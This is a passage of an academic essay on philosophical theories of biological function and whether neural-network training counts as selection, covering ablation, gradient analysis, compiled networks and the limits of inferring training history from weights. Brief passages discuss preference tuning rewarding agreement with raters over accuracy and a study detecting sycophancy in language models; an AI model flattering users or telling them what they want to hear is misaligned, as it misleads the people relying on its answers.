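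On their alternative, the goal-contribution account, a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring the contribution to be regular excludes flukes. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, headaches do not acquire the function of saving people from bombs.

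Hundertmark and colleagues reply that a mutation usually modifies a part that already has a function. The altered part inherits that function, and any new benefit is accidental until selection begins to favour it. If a new ability appeared from nowhere, they think it would have no function.

They also argue that the goal-contribution account needs history. If an epidemic of pneumonia damaged most people's lungs, lungs would no longer supply oxygen regularly. On that account, supplying oxygen would then stop being their function, and the damaged lungs would no longer count as failing at it. Regularity is also hard to define. Sperm rarely fertilize an egg, although that is their function, and doctors often use the sound of the heart to help keep people alive, although making sounds is not a function of the heart.

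Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, answer that one should look at the occasions when a trait does contribute to a goal. Sperm that contribute to reproduction almost always do so by fertilising an egg, and lungs that contribute to survival do so by supplying oxygen, even during an epidemic. They also suggest that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. On their view an effect can be selected for because it is already a function, which reverses the order of explanation in selected-effect theories.

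Hundertmark raises a difficulty for this answer. If no actual part needs to have the effect, then releasing eggs would be a function of the womb, because selection could favour a womb that released them. But if some must, a severe enough epidemic would again remove the function. This is a serious problem for the threshold as Dong and Piccinini state it, though they might avoid it by specifying which parts and conditions count.

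The two sides disagree more about what to call a "function" than about the facts. Dong and Piccinini accept that selection explains why many traits persist, and they allow a stronger sense of the word that implies selection for an effect. They therefore object to selected-effect theories without offering another explanation of why a part is there. For example, the bacterium's new enzyme is useful from the first day, but its usefulness can't explain how the bacterium came to have it.

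### More than one kind of function

Many philosophers of biology conclude that both main notions of function are legitimate. Godfrey-Smith's example is myelin, the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres. A biologist who says that myelin's function is to help signals travel efficiently may be explaining why animals have myelin or how the brain performs complex tasks. Both explanations can be correct and can be worded identically, but they need different evidence.

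One version of this pluralism holds that different branches of biology use different notions of function. Amundson and Lauder (1994) argue that anatomists use causal-role functions, partly because they consider it virtually impossible to identify how selection acted on a particular structure in the past. Researchers who study animal behaviour commonly use selected-effect functions.

Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, thinks that this division is too neat. Selection may also take place within an animal's lifetime, for example when the immune system multiplies the antibodies that fit an invader. He also endorses Neander's argument that physiologists describe a body in which every part works properly, because individual bodies vary enormously. On this argument, selected-effect theories are a good way to make sense of "properly". Garson concludes that both notions of function occur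 within a single field.

On Garson's view, then, one has to look at each claim about function separately, and the evidence behind it is often a useful guide to what it means. Two studies of animal markings, for example, both used the word "function". Researchers studying zebra stripes collected historical data on where tsetse flies had lived, which would have been odd unless they were making a claim about the past. Researchers studying the eyespots on butterflies' wings examined only how the spots now help butterflies survive, which they do by drawing attacks away from vital organs.

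### How much of the human genome is functional?

Geneticists argued publicly about these two notions after the ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue the functional parts of human DNA, reported in 2012 that about 80 per cent of the genome was functional. This made headlines because many people then thought that most human DNA was junk. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it showed a reproducible sign of biochemical activity, for example if cells copied it into RNA or a protein attached to it.

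Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that selection preserves less than 10 per cent of the genome. If 80 per cent were functional, they argued, at least 70 per cent would have a function that harmful mutations could never damage. They thought it more likely that ENCODE had used the wrong definition of function.

Ford Doolittle, also in 2013, asked what ENCODE would find in genomes much larger than ours, such as a lungfish's. If the number of functional elements rose with genome size, that could be because lungfish are more complex than people, or because ENCODE's definition includes much DNA that biologists would not normally call functional.

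According to Garson, critics accused ENCODE of conflating causal-role and selected-effect functions. He calls the consortium's claims "probably exaggerated" in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*. Even on Cummins's definition, the 80 per cent figure seems too high, since a protein can attach to DNA without contributing to anything the cell does.

Manolis Kellis and other members of the consortium responded in 2014 by distinguishing three kinds of evidence. Biochemical evidence shows that a stretch of DNA is active, though the activity may be noise. Genetic evidence comes from altering the DNA and observing what changes. This is the closest equivalent to an ablation, and redundancy can make the results misleading in the same way. Evolutionary evidence comes from comparing species. If a sequence has changed less than it would have by chance, selection has probably been removing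 mutations, but this method can miss DNA that became useful only recently.

Kellis and colleagues recommended combining all three kinds of evidence. Only the evolutionary evidence bears directly on past selection, and it shows that selection preserved a sequence but not which of the sequence's effects mattered. It also requires other genomes for comparison, so a single human genome is not enough.

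## Whether gradient descent selects for effects

A developer who keeps enough checkpoints can know a network's training history in far more detail than any biologist knows a genome's evolutionary history. The training history reveals selected-effect functions only if training is a selection process, and people disagree about whether it is. The online essay *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics. Critics of the comparison reply that training has no equivalent of the bacteria that die.

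### The case against

Antibiotic resistance spreads because a population contains different strains, the drug kills some of them, and the rest multiply. An ordinary training run has only one set of weights at a time, and a low loss does not produce more copies of it. Each step calculates new weights from the current ones whether the loss is high or low, so the loss affects only how the weights change.

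Buller's weaker theory does not require competing variants, but it does require a trait to have helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Gradient descent does not meet this requirement even if each step is treated as making a slightly altered copy of the network, because the network gets its next update whether or not a given head is useful.

The changes also arise differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection then sorts them. Gradient descent calculates which direction would help and moves the weights that way. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes a similar contrast in neuroscience. In neural selection, the brain forms many connections more or less at random and then eliminates some. In neural construction, activity makes connections grow where the brain is likely to use them. Garson thinks neural selection creates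 new functions, but he does not count construction as selection. Gradient descent looks more like construction.

An experiment on kittens shows how to look for selection. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months, after which most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The covered eye lost its connections because the open eye was active. Disuse alone could not explain the loss, because kittens raised in complete darkness kept roughly the normal proportion of cells that responded to both eyes. The comparable question for a network is whether what happens to one component depends on what other components do.

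### Retention without copying

Garson's generalized theory drops the requirement of copying. It counts an activity as a trait's function if the activity led the trait to reproduce more or last longer than others in its population. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. Garson argues that this history explains why a neuron is there, and accounts for the possibility of malfunction, just as well as a history of reproduction would.

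The obvious objection is that hard rocks on a beach are differentially retained as soft ones wear away, but nobody thinks that their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson added that each member of a population must interact with many others, not only its neighbours. Critics found cases that pass this test too, such as rocks in a tumbler.

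Peter Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. A mouse that reaches the food first competes with a slower mouse, but a mouse that falls off a ledge onto another does not. Hard rocks don't compete with soft ones in this sense, because grinding a soft rock wears down the hard one too. Garson finds the proposal too broad, since an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others without competing with them, and too narrow, since animals can help each other reach the water.

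His revised definition therefore requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to share a resource. Each member's use of the resource must affect the others' ability to use it, and thereby their chances of persisting. This excludes the rocks, which share no resource.

Pierrick Bourrat objects that biologists define populations in several ways, and that Garson's choice among them is arbitrary. For example, Richard Lewontin counted it as natural selection when two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates with unlimited food, but on Garson's definition the strains are not one population. Garson replies that definitions based on place and time let the investigator choose the boundaries, whereas functions should not depend on anyone's interests. That requirement is hard to meet in neural networks, because researchers usually decide what counts as a component.

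### What the gradient measures

Gradient descent never removes a component to see what happens, but it calculates something closely related. Suppose we multiply a component's output by a number m, called a gate. At m = 1 the network is intact, and at m = 0 the component is zero-ablated. If L(m) is the loss, a straight-line approximation from the intact network gives:

L(0) − L(1) ≈ −dL/dm, with the derivative taken at m = 1

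The right-hand side is a first-order estimate of the damage that ablation would do. By the chain rule,

dL/dm = h₁g₁ + h₂g₂ + … + hₙgₙ

where the h's are the numbers in the component's output and each g is the slope of the loss with respect to one of them. The computer already works out these slopes at every step, on its way to the slopes for the weights. For mean ablation, the gate multiplies only the output's deviation from its average.

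The estimate is local, as the earlier invented example shows. Suppose the later layers don't change, while the component separates singular from plural subjects more widely at each of three stages of training.

| Output for singular and plural | Loss | Estimated effect of mean ablation | True effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 and 6.1 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
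| 4 and 8 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Early on, the estimate is close to the true value. By the last stage it is almost zero, although the model depends on the component more than ever. The loss is now so low that slightly weakening the component would barely raise it.

The gate derivative also has a direct connection to the weight update. An attention head's output is proportional to its output weights, so scaling the output by m is the same as scaling those weights. The derivative therefore equals the sum of each output weight times its slope. If S is the sum of the squares of the output weights, a small step of plain gradient descent changes it as follows:

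change in S ≈ 2η × (estimated ablation effect)

Gradient descent increases a head's output weights if, according to the estimate, removing the head would raise the loss, and decreases them if removing it would lower the loss. This relation is only approximate for refined versions of gradient descent, because they rescale the slopes.

Gradient descent still adjusts all the weights slightly rather than choosing whether to keep or discard a component. It does not try the network without the head or reject any variant. The adjustment may also change what the head's output means, so a harmful head may become useful instead of disappearing.

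Weight decay brings training closer to selection. Many training programs shrink every weight by a small proportion at each step, unless the slope of the loss pushes the other way. With a decay rate of λ, the formula becomes:

change in S ≈ 2η × (estimated ablation effect − λS)

Under weight decay, a head's weights shrink toward zero unless the head keeps lowering the loss enough to offset the decay. This resembles the recent selection that maintains a trait in Godfrey-Smith's modern-history version of the selected-effect theory.

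### Whether weights or circuits form a population

Individual weights are poor candidates for the population that Garson's theory requires. Training normally changes their values without adding or removing any weights, so one weight cannot outlast another.

Components and circuits are better candidates, because they share a limited resource, the remaining error. In the invented example, when no other component helps, the loss initially falls by about 0.5 per unit of log odds added in favour of the right verb. Once another component supplies log odds of 3, the initial rate is only about 0.05. The second component then receives about a tenth of the gradient it would otherwise receive, and weight decay may shrink it to almost nothing.

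Without weight decay, the second component might stay small. Garson's account of the brain suggests that unequal growth would not be enough for selection. If one neuron forms more synapses than another, he says, that is not selection among synapses, because none of the existing synapses is more likely to last.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied a small network in which something like competition between circuits occurs. They trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Such networks represent the numbers as points around circles, each with the numbers in a different order. With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles. Traces of all 29 were present in the random starting weights, but only three to five circles survived training, which used strong weight decay.

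Circles with a stronger starting signal were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85. When the researchers greatly strengthened one circle before training, it survived almost every time. More circles survived when the network had more dimensions to represent each number, as one would expect if the circles were competing for space. The circles also depended on one another, since a trained network could not do the task with only one, but three were enough for a loss near zero.

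The surviving circles plausibly meet Garson's revised definition, since circles share a resource and some disappear. Helping with addition explains why the surviving circles withstood weight decay, but not why they survived instead of others that could have done the same job. That depended largely on the random starting weights. The function would therefore be the same whichever circles survived.

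Garson's allowance for cooperation also applies to larger strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer that first learned to use examples in its prompt and later relied more on information stored in its weights. The two strategies competed during training but also helped each other. When the researchers changed the data so that the example in the question matched one in the prompt, the early strategy persisted.

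### Imaginary populations and populations of one

Another argument for calling training a form of selection is mathematical. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and accepts or rejects them according to the loss. They proved that when the changes are very small, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, which cancels out when averaged over many runs.

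The Price equation leads to a similar result. The geneticist George Price used it to divide the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

change in average = covariance between trait and relative fitness + average change in transmission

The first term of the Price equation measures selection, and the second covers changes between parents and their offspring. Imagine many copies of a network that differ slightly in one weight, with variance V. If each extra unit of loss reduces a copy's relative fitness by s, the first term is approximately −sV times the slope of the loss, which is the gradient descent update with a learning rate of sV. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has used the Price equation to argue that natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods share one mathematical form.

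These results explain why the two processes often reach similar outcomes, but they do not show that training is selection. A real training run has one network, so V is zero and the first term disappears. In the Price equation, the whole change then counts as transmission, as though every mutation had been biased towards lower loss. If having a function depends on retention in an actual population, it is not enough that an imaginary population would have moved in the same direction.

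In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection does not need a population. On this account, a single system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some states persist longer than others, and each state's persistence resembles that of recent states. Take a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Finding the combination by guessing all 23 letters at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock.

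Arthur applies the three conditions to gradient descent. Random batches make the weights vary, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar. States far from the optimum change quickly because their slopes are steep, so states near the optimum persist longer. Arthur acknowledges that the gradient directs the variation, but thinks counting such a biased search as selection does little harm. He compares it with selective breeding. The comparison is weak because a breeder mostly chooses among variants that have already arisen.

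Persistence is also a doubtful sign of usefulness here. A weight with a slope of zero stays where it is, whether its value is ideal or has no effect. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, some weights connect to pixels that are blank in every image. Without weight decay, these weights would keep their random starting values throughout training. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state more persistent, and this definition seems to fit these useless weights as well as good ones.

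### Functions derived from the training process

Learned parts might have selected-effect functions even if training is not selection. Millikan's idea of derived functions, which explains how a new can opener has a function, also applies to products of nature. A chameleon in an unfamiliar place might produce a colour pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it was selected for hiding chameleons in this way. Brandon Conley argues that the same idea can give functions to new synapses, which would make Garson's extension of the theory unnecessary.

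On this view, head L13 H7 could have a function because engineers designed its training to produce networks that predict text, even though there was no population and the gradient directed the changes. But every head in pythia-1b would then have the same function, helping to predict text. To conclude that L13 H7 is for carrying grammatical number, one would still have to show that training produced the head because it helped by carrying number. A neuron that never helped might also have the general function, unless the theory limits derived functions to parts that came about in the right way.

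Garson accepts that derived functions exist but objects that it can be hard to tell which mechanism a part gets its function from. For example, a brain area that helps people recognise written words might get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations. This is less of a problem for a network with only one stage of training and a known loss. Garson also replies to Conley that requiring copies does not exclude every odd case. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, and smoothness does not seem to have a function there either.

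### A record of what paid off

Whatever we call the process, it is possible to measure which changes lowered the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss-change allocation, which divides the total change in loss among a network's weights. It starts from an identity in calculus:

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ∇L is the list of their slopes, and the integral follows the path the weights took during training. One weight's contribution in one step is approximately its slope times its movement. If a weight with a slope of 0.2 falls by 0.002, its contribution is −0.0004, which means its movement reduced the loss. The method computes the slopes over the whole training set, although each update uses only a small batch.

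Curvature makes the simple version very inaccurate. It overestimated the total fall in loss by 171 per cent in one digit-recognition network, and by more than 4,000 per cent in another configuration. Lan and colleagues therefore averaged the slopes at the beginning, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1:4:1, and split steps further when necessary. This kept the total error below 1 per cent.

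They applied the method to small networks that classify images. At a typical step, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights that affected the loss lowered it, and the rest raised it. Individual weights also kept switching between lowering the loss and raising it. In one network, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. The networks learned because the helpful movements slightly outweighed the harmful ones.

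In that same network, the changes that training made to the first and last layers raised the loss overall. Ablating the last layer would be disastrous, because every output has to pass through it, yet training improved when the researchers froze it at its random starting values. They suspected that its updates lagged behind changes in other layers, and the layer began to lower the loss when they made its updates depend on more recent information.

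Freezing the first layer brought no such improvement, because nearby layers then helped less. A layer's share of the credit is therefore not the same as the difference its learning made. The method records what each movement contributed in the actual training run, but other layers might have moved differently if that layer had not learned.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extended the method in two useful ways. They measured the change in loss on each training example separately, and they credited movement along chosen directions that combine many weights. For an example x and a direction b, the main term is:

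(slope of the loss on x along b) × (movement along b)

They chose directions in which the loss curves sharply, so they added a correction for curvature. They then grouped examples whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

One test used a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the positions of the digits. The new method also identified the skill of carrying a digit, which was hidden in the ordinary curves. It found interpretable groups in English text as well. Applying a method like this to the agreement circuit could show whether the changes behind L13 H7 lowered the loss on sentences that required agreement, or mainly on others.

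### When two effects always occur together

A component may have two effects on every input, as a heart both pumps and thumps, so knowing which examples benefited does not always show which effect training favoured. The gate derivative can often separate the two effects because it is a sum over the parts of the component's output. If later layers use only one part, the other contributes zero to the sum. For L13 H7, calculating the derivative at earlier checkpoints could show whether the single direction that Yao and colleagues found in the finished model was also the one lowering the loss while the head was growing.

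Two descriptions of what a component responds to are harder to separate. Suppose every plural subject in the training text referred to several things, and every singular subject to one. A head that tracked grammatical number would then produce the same output, and the same loss, as a head that tracked how many things there were. If two weights took these cues as inputs of equal strength, they would receive identical gradients at every step, and training would never change the difference between them. Any difference in how strongly the cues were weighted would come from the weights' starting values rather than from the loss.

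Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies. Neander holds that the frog's visual response has the function of detecting small, dark, moving things, while Millikan holds that its function is to find food. Sober's distinction settles such cases when the two properties can vary separately, as size and colour can in his toy, but in the imagined training text they never do. Retraining on different text could show which cue a network tends to learn, but it would not change the fact that the two cues never varied separately in the first run.

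Real English contains words like "scissors". In sentences with such words, only tracking grammatical number helps to predict the verb, so training should favour it to some extent. How strongly depends on how often such sentences occur. Examining the data may therefore reveal more about what training selected for than examining the network.

### Prediction and reinforcement

Reinforcement learning looks more like selection than next-token training does. In next-token training, the correct token comes from the text. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a correct token with a probability of one in a thousand gets nearly the strongest push possible.

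In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward function scores them. If the model chooses among a fixed list of answers, and each has its own raw score, the average change in an answer's score is:

η × p × (its reward − the average reward)

The factor p appears because the model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. If the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand and earns a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0, its average push is about 0.001η. Next-token training would give it a push of 0.999η, roughly a thousand times as much.

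Immunologists once debated two theories that differ in a similar way. On the "instructionist" theory, a foreign particle moulds an antibody into the right shape. Niels Jerne instead proposed a selectionist theory, on which the body makes many antibodies at random and multiplies those that fit. As Garson recounts, the selectionist theory later helped inspire theories of neural selection. Next-token training is closer to the instructionist theory, and reinforcement learning is closer to Jerne's.

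Both Millikan and Garson accept that trial and error can create functions, for example when an infant learns which cry brings its father. A model's possible answers also share a limited resource, since their probabilities must add up to one. So there is a good case that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours. The case that it selects among components is weaker, because training still uses a gradient to turn rewards into weight changes. A reward also reinforces everything in the answer that earned it. If polite openings happen to accompany correct answers, training may reinforce politeness too, even though the reward function scores only correctness.

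### The dispute about language models

Whether training counts as selection affects a debate about whether language models' internal states can refer to the world. In teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends partly on its function, usually its selected-effect function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training is a form of selection through learning and that it can give a model's states functions that involve the world.

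Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. They argue that if the people judging the answers prefer accurate ones, training selects internal states that track facts. Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that such a marginal procedure could hardly determine whether a model's words are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive is a separate question from what gives its states meaning, so a small amount of training could still give those states meaning.

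Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that next-token training can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activation space that represent each square as the player's own, the opponent's or empty. When they changed a square's representation, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. These experiments establish what the directions do in the trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the directions emerged because they helped the model predict moves, which is plausible but does not follow from the experiments alone.

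Critics accept that training shapes a model's states but deny that it connects them to the world in the right way. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that next-token training leads models to represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms that had to find food and escape danger. On this view, a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

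Accuracy and being believed by raters are another pair of properties that usually occur together. But if a rater mistakenly prefers a false answer, preference tuning makes that answer more likely. By Sober's test, training therefore selects for agreement with the rater, and accuracy increases as a by-product, to the extent that raters are right. The argument is much weaker when a program checks the answers directly, for example by testing whether a model's chess move is legal, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's belief.

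## Whether a finished model can reveal what was selected

Most of the evidence so far about what training favours comes from the training run itself, in the form of checkpoints, slopes, training data or rewards. People outside the company that trained a model often have none of these. They have the finished weights and can run as many ablations as they like. A short argument concludes that this could never prove what a part was selected for:

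1. A part's selected-effect function depends on its history.
2. The final weights, the test inputs and the ablation procedure together fix the result of every ablation.
3. Different histories can end in the same weights.

If all three premises are true, two models could give the same result on every possible ablation even though their parts had different selected-effect functions. No set of ablation results therefore entails a claim about selected-effect function. The histories in premise 3 must differ in what they selected for, because a change such as swapping two batches would probably leave the functions the same.

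### Two weights with three histories

A network with only two weights is enough to show how this can happen. Its output is w₁ + w₂, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

Suppose both weights end at 0.5, so the output is exactly right and the loss is zero. Setting either weight to zero halves the output and raises the loss to 0.125. Setting both to zero raises it to 0.5.

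At least three training runs could have produced these weights. In one, both weights start at zero and train together. Their slopes are always equal, so they rise side by side. In another, the developer trains w₁ alone until it reaches 0.5, freezes it, and then trains w₂. In the last, the developer sets w₁ to 0.5 before training and never lets it change, so only w₂ learns. Loss-change allocation, which credits each fall in the loss to the weights whose movement produced it, gives a different answer for each run:

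| History | Credit to w₁ | Credit to w₂ | Rise in loss if either weight is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| w₁ first, then w₂ | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| w₁ frozen at 0.5 from the start | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When w₁ moves first, it reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, and w₂ then reduces it to 0. When w₁ is frozen, training starts with a loss of 0.125.

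In both of the first two histories, each weight grew because its growth lowered the loss. A selected-effect theorist who accepts training as selection could therefore give both weights the same function in both runs, despite the different numbers. The frozen weight is a real counterexample. Its value is 0.5 because the developer chose that number, and its effect on the loss played no part in keeping it there. Yet ablating it gives the same result as ablating w₂, which training changed because of its effect on the loss.

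### Networks that nobody trained

Larger networks can also have working parts that no training produced. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. One of these programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one layer marks each x and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Two other layers do nothing, but are included because the design has to start with an attention layer and alternate between two kinds of layer.

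Ablating the compiled network's attention head would ruin the count, and ablating an idle layer would change nothing. The same ablations would give the same results in a trained network with the same weights. Such a network is at least possible, since Lindner and colleagues describe their examples as weights that "could, in principle, be learned". The claim that training selected the head for counting would be true only of the trained network.

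On Millikan's theory, the compiled head could still derive a function from the programmer's intentions, as a new can opener does. Both heads would then be for counting, but only the trained head would have that function because of its training.

Millikan's definition requires a part to be a copy of earlier parts that did something useful. A downloaded copy of pythia-1b meets this requirement, so its heads inherit whatever functions the original heads had. This makes a weight-for-weight copy a weaker counterexample than a network that has the same weights by coincidence, which is a closer equivalent of Swampman.

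Until recently, compiled networks were mostly small teaching examples. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra write the weights of small game-playing networks directly. The resulting networks outplayed ones trained for 100 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language models that write such networks first decide what each unit should compute and then choose weights that compute it. The reason for each unit is then recorded in the design notes, if the language model supplies any.

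A single network can also mix trained and untrained parts. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, inserted arithmetic circuits into two pretrained language models without any gradient steps. The altered models scored 99.17 and 100 per cent on six-digit arithmetic, and the circuits' non-zero weights made up less than 0.06 per cent of each model. Sah also ablated each of the design's five building blocks in turn. Someone who downloaded one of these models could find the arithmetic circuit by the usual methods, show that arithmetic depends on it, and wrongly conclude that training had selected it for arithmetic.

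### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1 follows from the selected-effect theory. Garson writes that a trait's function "depends entirely on its history, not on its current dispositions". Dong and Piccinini would reject this as an account of what "function" means, but rejecting it does not help anyone learn about training from ablations. The argument still holds if "selected-effect function" is replaced by "what training selected the part for", which is a claim about the past on any theory of function.

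Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Resample ablation involves chance, but the weights, inputs and procedure still fix the probability of each result. The same is true of other tests, including training the finished model further to see how it changes. The premise allows for outside information, however. A researcher who runs ablations on the model's actual training data is using a fact about its history, so the results are better evidence of what was selected than results from invented sentences would be.

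The compiled networks support premise 3, and so does research on whether developers can prove they have removed someone's data from a model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that different datasets can produce the same model. They conclude that which data a model learned from is a fact about the training process, and that nobody can establish it from the weights.

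This is because gradient descent uses only the average slope over a batch. Suppose the two-weight network trains on pairs of examples. If both targets are 1, the weights grow until the output is 1. If one target is 0 and the other is 2, the average slope at each step is the same as in the first run, so the weights follow the same path. But in the first run, growth lowers the loss on every example. In the second, it raises the loss from 0 to 0.5 on examples with a target of 0 and lowers it from 2 to 0.5 on the others. Even a full set of checkpoints would not show which examples had a lower loss with larger weights.

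Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, 2026) make the same point about complete records of weight updates, which can be consistent with data that the developer never used. But exact matches are harder to find in practice than in theory. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, 2024) found that existing methods produce substitutes that differ detectably from the originals.

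Even if Premise 3 is true, some histories do not fit some sets of weights. In the two-weight network, training both weights together never changes the difference between them, because their slopes are equal. If the final weights were 0.7 and 0.3, someone who knew that both had started at zero could rule out ordinary joint training.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra describes a real case in which either of two training histories could explain the same finished models. Saphra's team trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters, which generalised to new text in different ways. The team suspected that some runs had become trapped, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. The team had to look at checkpoints to find out. Models near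 the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported the team's suspicion, although some other runs moved to the better cluster.

### Evidence without entailment

The argument rules out proof, but scientists rarely have proof about the past. Garson compares having a function to other historical properties, such as being an igneous rock. A rock's present state doesn't entail that it formed from molten material, since an exact duplicate could in principle have formed another way. Geologists still identify igneous rocks by their crystal patterns, which other processes seldom produce.

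Defenders of ablation can likewise reply that a complex part whose pieces fit together to do a job is unlikely to have arisen without selection, so finding one is good evidence of selection. Saphra, who coined "interpretability creationism" for the habit of studying only finished models, accepts part of this. Saphra writes in The Gradient that the purpose of many organs, such as eyes and hearts, was obvious even to ancient people.

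The agreement circuit in pythia-1b, whose neurons and attention head work in sequence, fits this description. Random weights would almost never produce such a circuit. The reply works less well for simple structures. In the network that learned modular addition, for example, traces of all 29 circles were already in the random starting weights.

#### Telling written weights from trained ones

A complex part of a network may also have been written by a language model, though at present such networks are often easy to recognise. Lehmann asked language models to write networks that play 20 unpublished games (*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, 2026). When the models also designed the networks' architecture, 93 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Gradient descent from random starting weights would be very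 unlikely to produce such round numbers.

A network's pattern of failures can also be evidence about what shaped it. Lehmann compared written and trained weights in the same fixed architecture. When the games were drawn in an unfamiliar style, the trained networks' performance fell by 34 to 79 percentage points and the written networks' by at most 8. Whoever wrote the weights had read the games' source code, while the trained networks had learned only from examples of play on a limited set of levels.

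Such clues are reliable only if nobody has removed them. Random noise the size of one early training update removed most of the success of Lehmann's original written networks. When Lehmann asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three language models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more. The possibility of removal is a reason for caution about a model downloaded from an anonymous source, but it matters little for a model like pythia-1b, whose developers published its checkpoints.

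Takehi and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from weights to training task. They gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, and it identified the game the network had learned as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. Weights can evidently be strong evidence of a training task. But the inference probably relies on what the network can do, and ability alone doesn't show that a network was trained, because GPT-6 Astra can write game-playing networks that have had no training.

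The method also missed a subtler trait, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that the model could not identify which of two language models was sycophantic from their weights alone, but could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

#### Selection for what?

For most published models, nobody seriously doubts that training produced the parts. The difficult question is which of a part's effects training favoured, and here the complexity of the part is much weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows why. For two rival histories, A and B:

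odds of A after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

Suppose two hypotheses about why training favoured an attention head start out equally likely. Hypothesis A is that the head carried grammatical number, and hypothesis B is that it carried how many things the subject refers to. A researcher ablates the head, and the model gets more verbs wrong. If this result had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, the odds of A rise only from 1 to 1.125, or a probability of 53 per cent. The result hardly helps to choose between the hypotheses because both made it likely.

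A test on words like "scissors" would be more informative. Suppose the head carries a plural signal even when there is only one pair of scissors, a result with a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The odds of A are now about 10 to 1. These invented numbers illustrate why Mace recommends tests that separate particular candidates.

The calculation covered only two histories. A head might instead have formed because it carried information about how many things there were, and switched to grammatical number later. Such a head would also pass the scissors test. The test directly establishes what the head does now, so using the result as evidence about the past requires assuming that the head's job has not changed.

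In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra discusses two ways that assumption could fail. A head might be useful early in training but become unnecessary once the model has found a better method. If other components have meanwhile adjusted to the head's output, for example by cancelling it out as noise, removing the head would damage the model, and a vestige would look essential. Conversely, an ablation may have no effect even though the model could not have reached its final form without the component, just as webbing for gliding may have to evolve before wings can.

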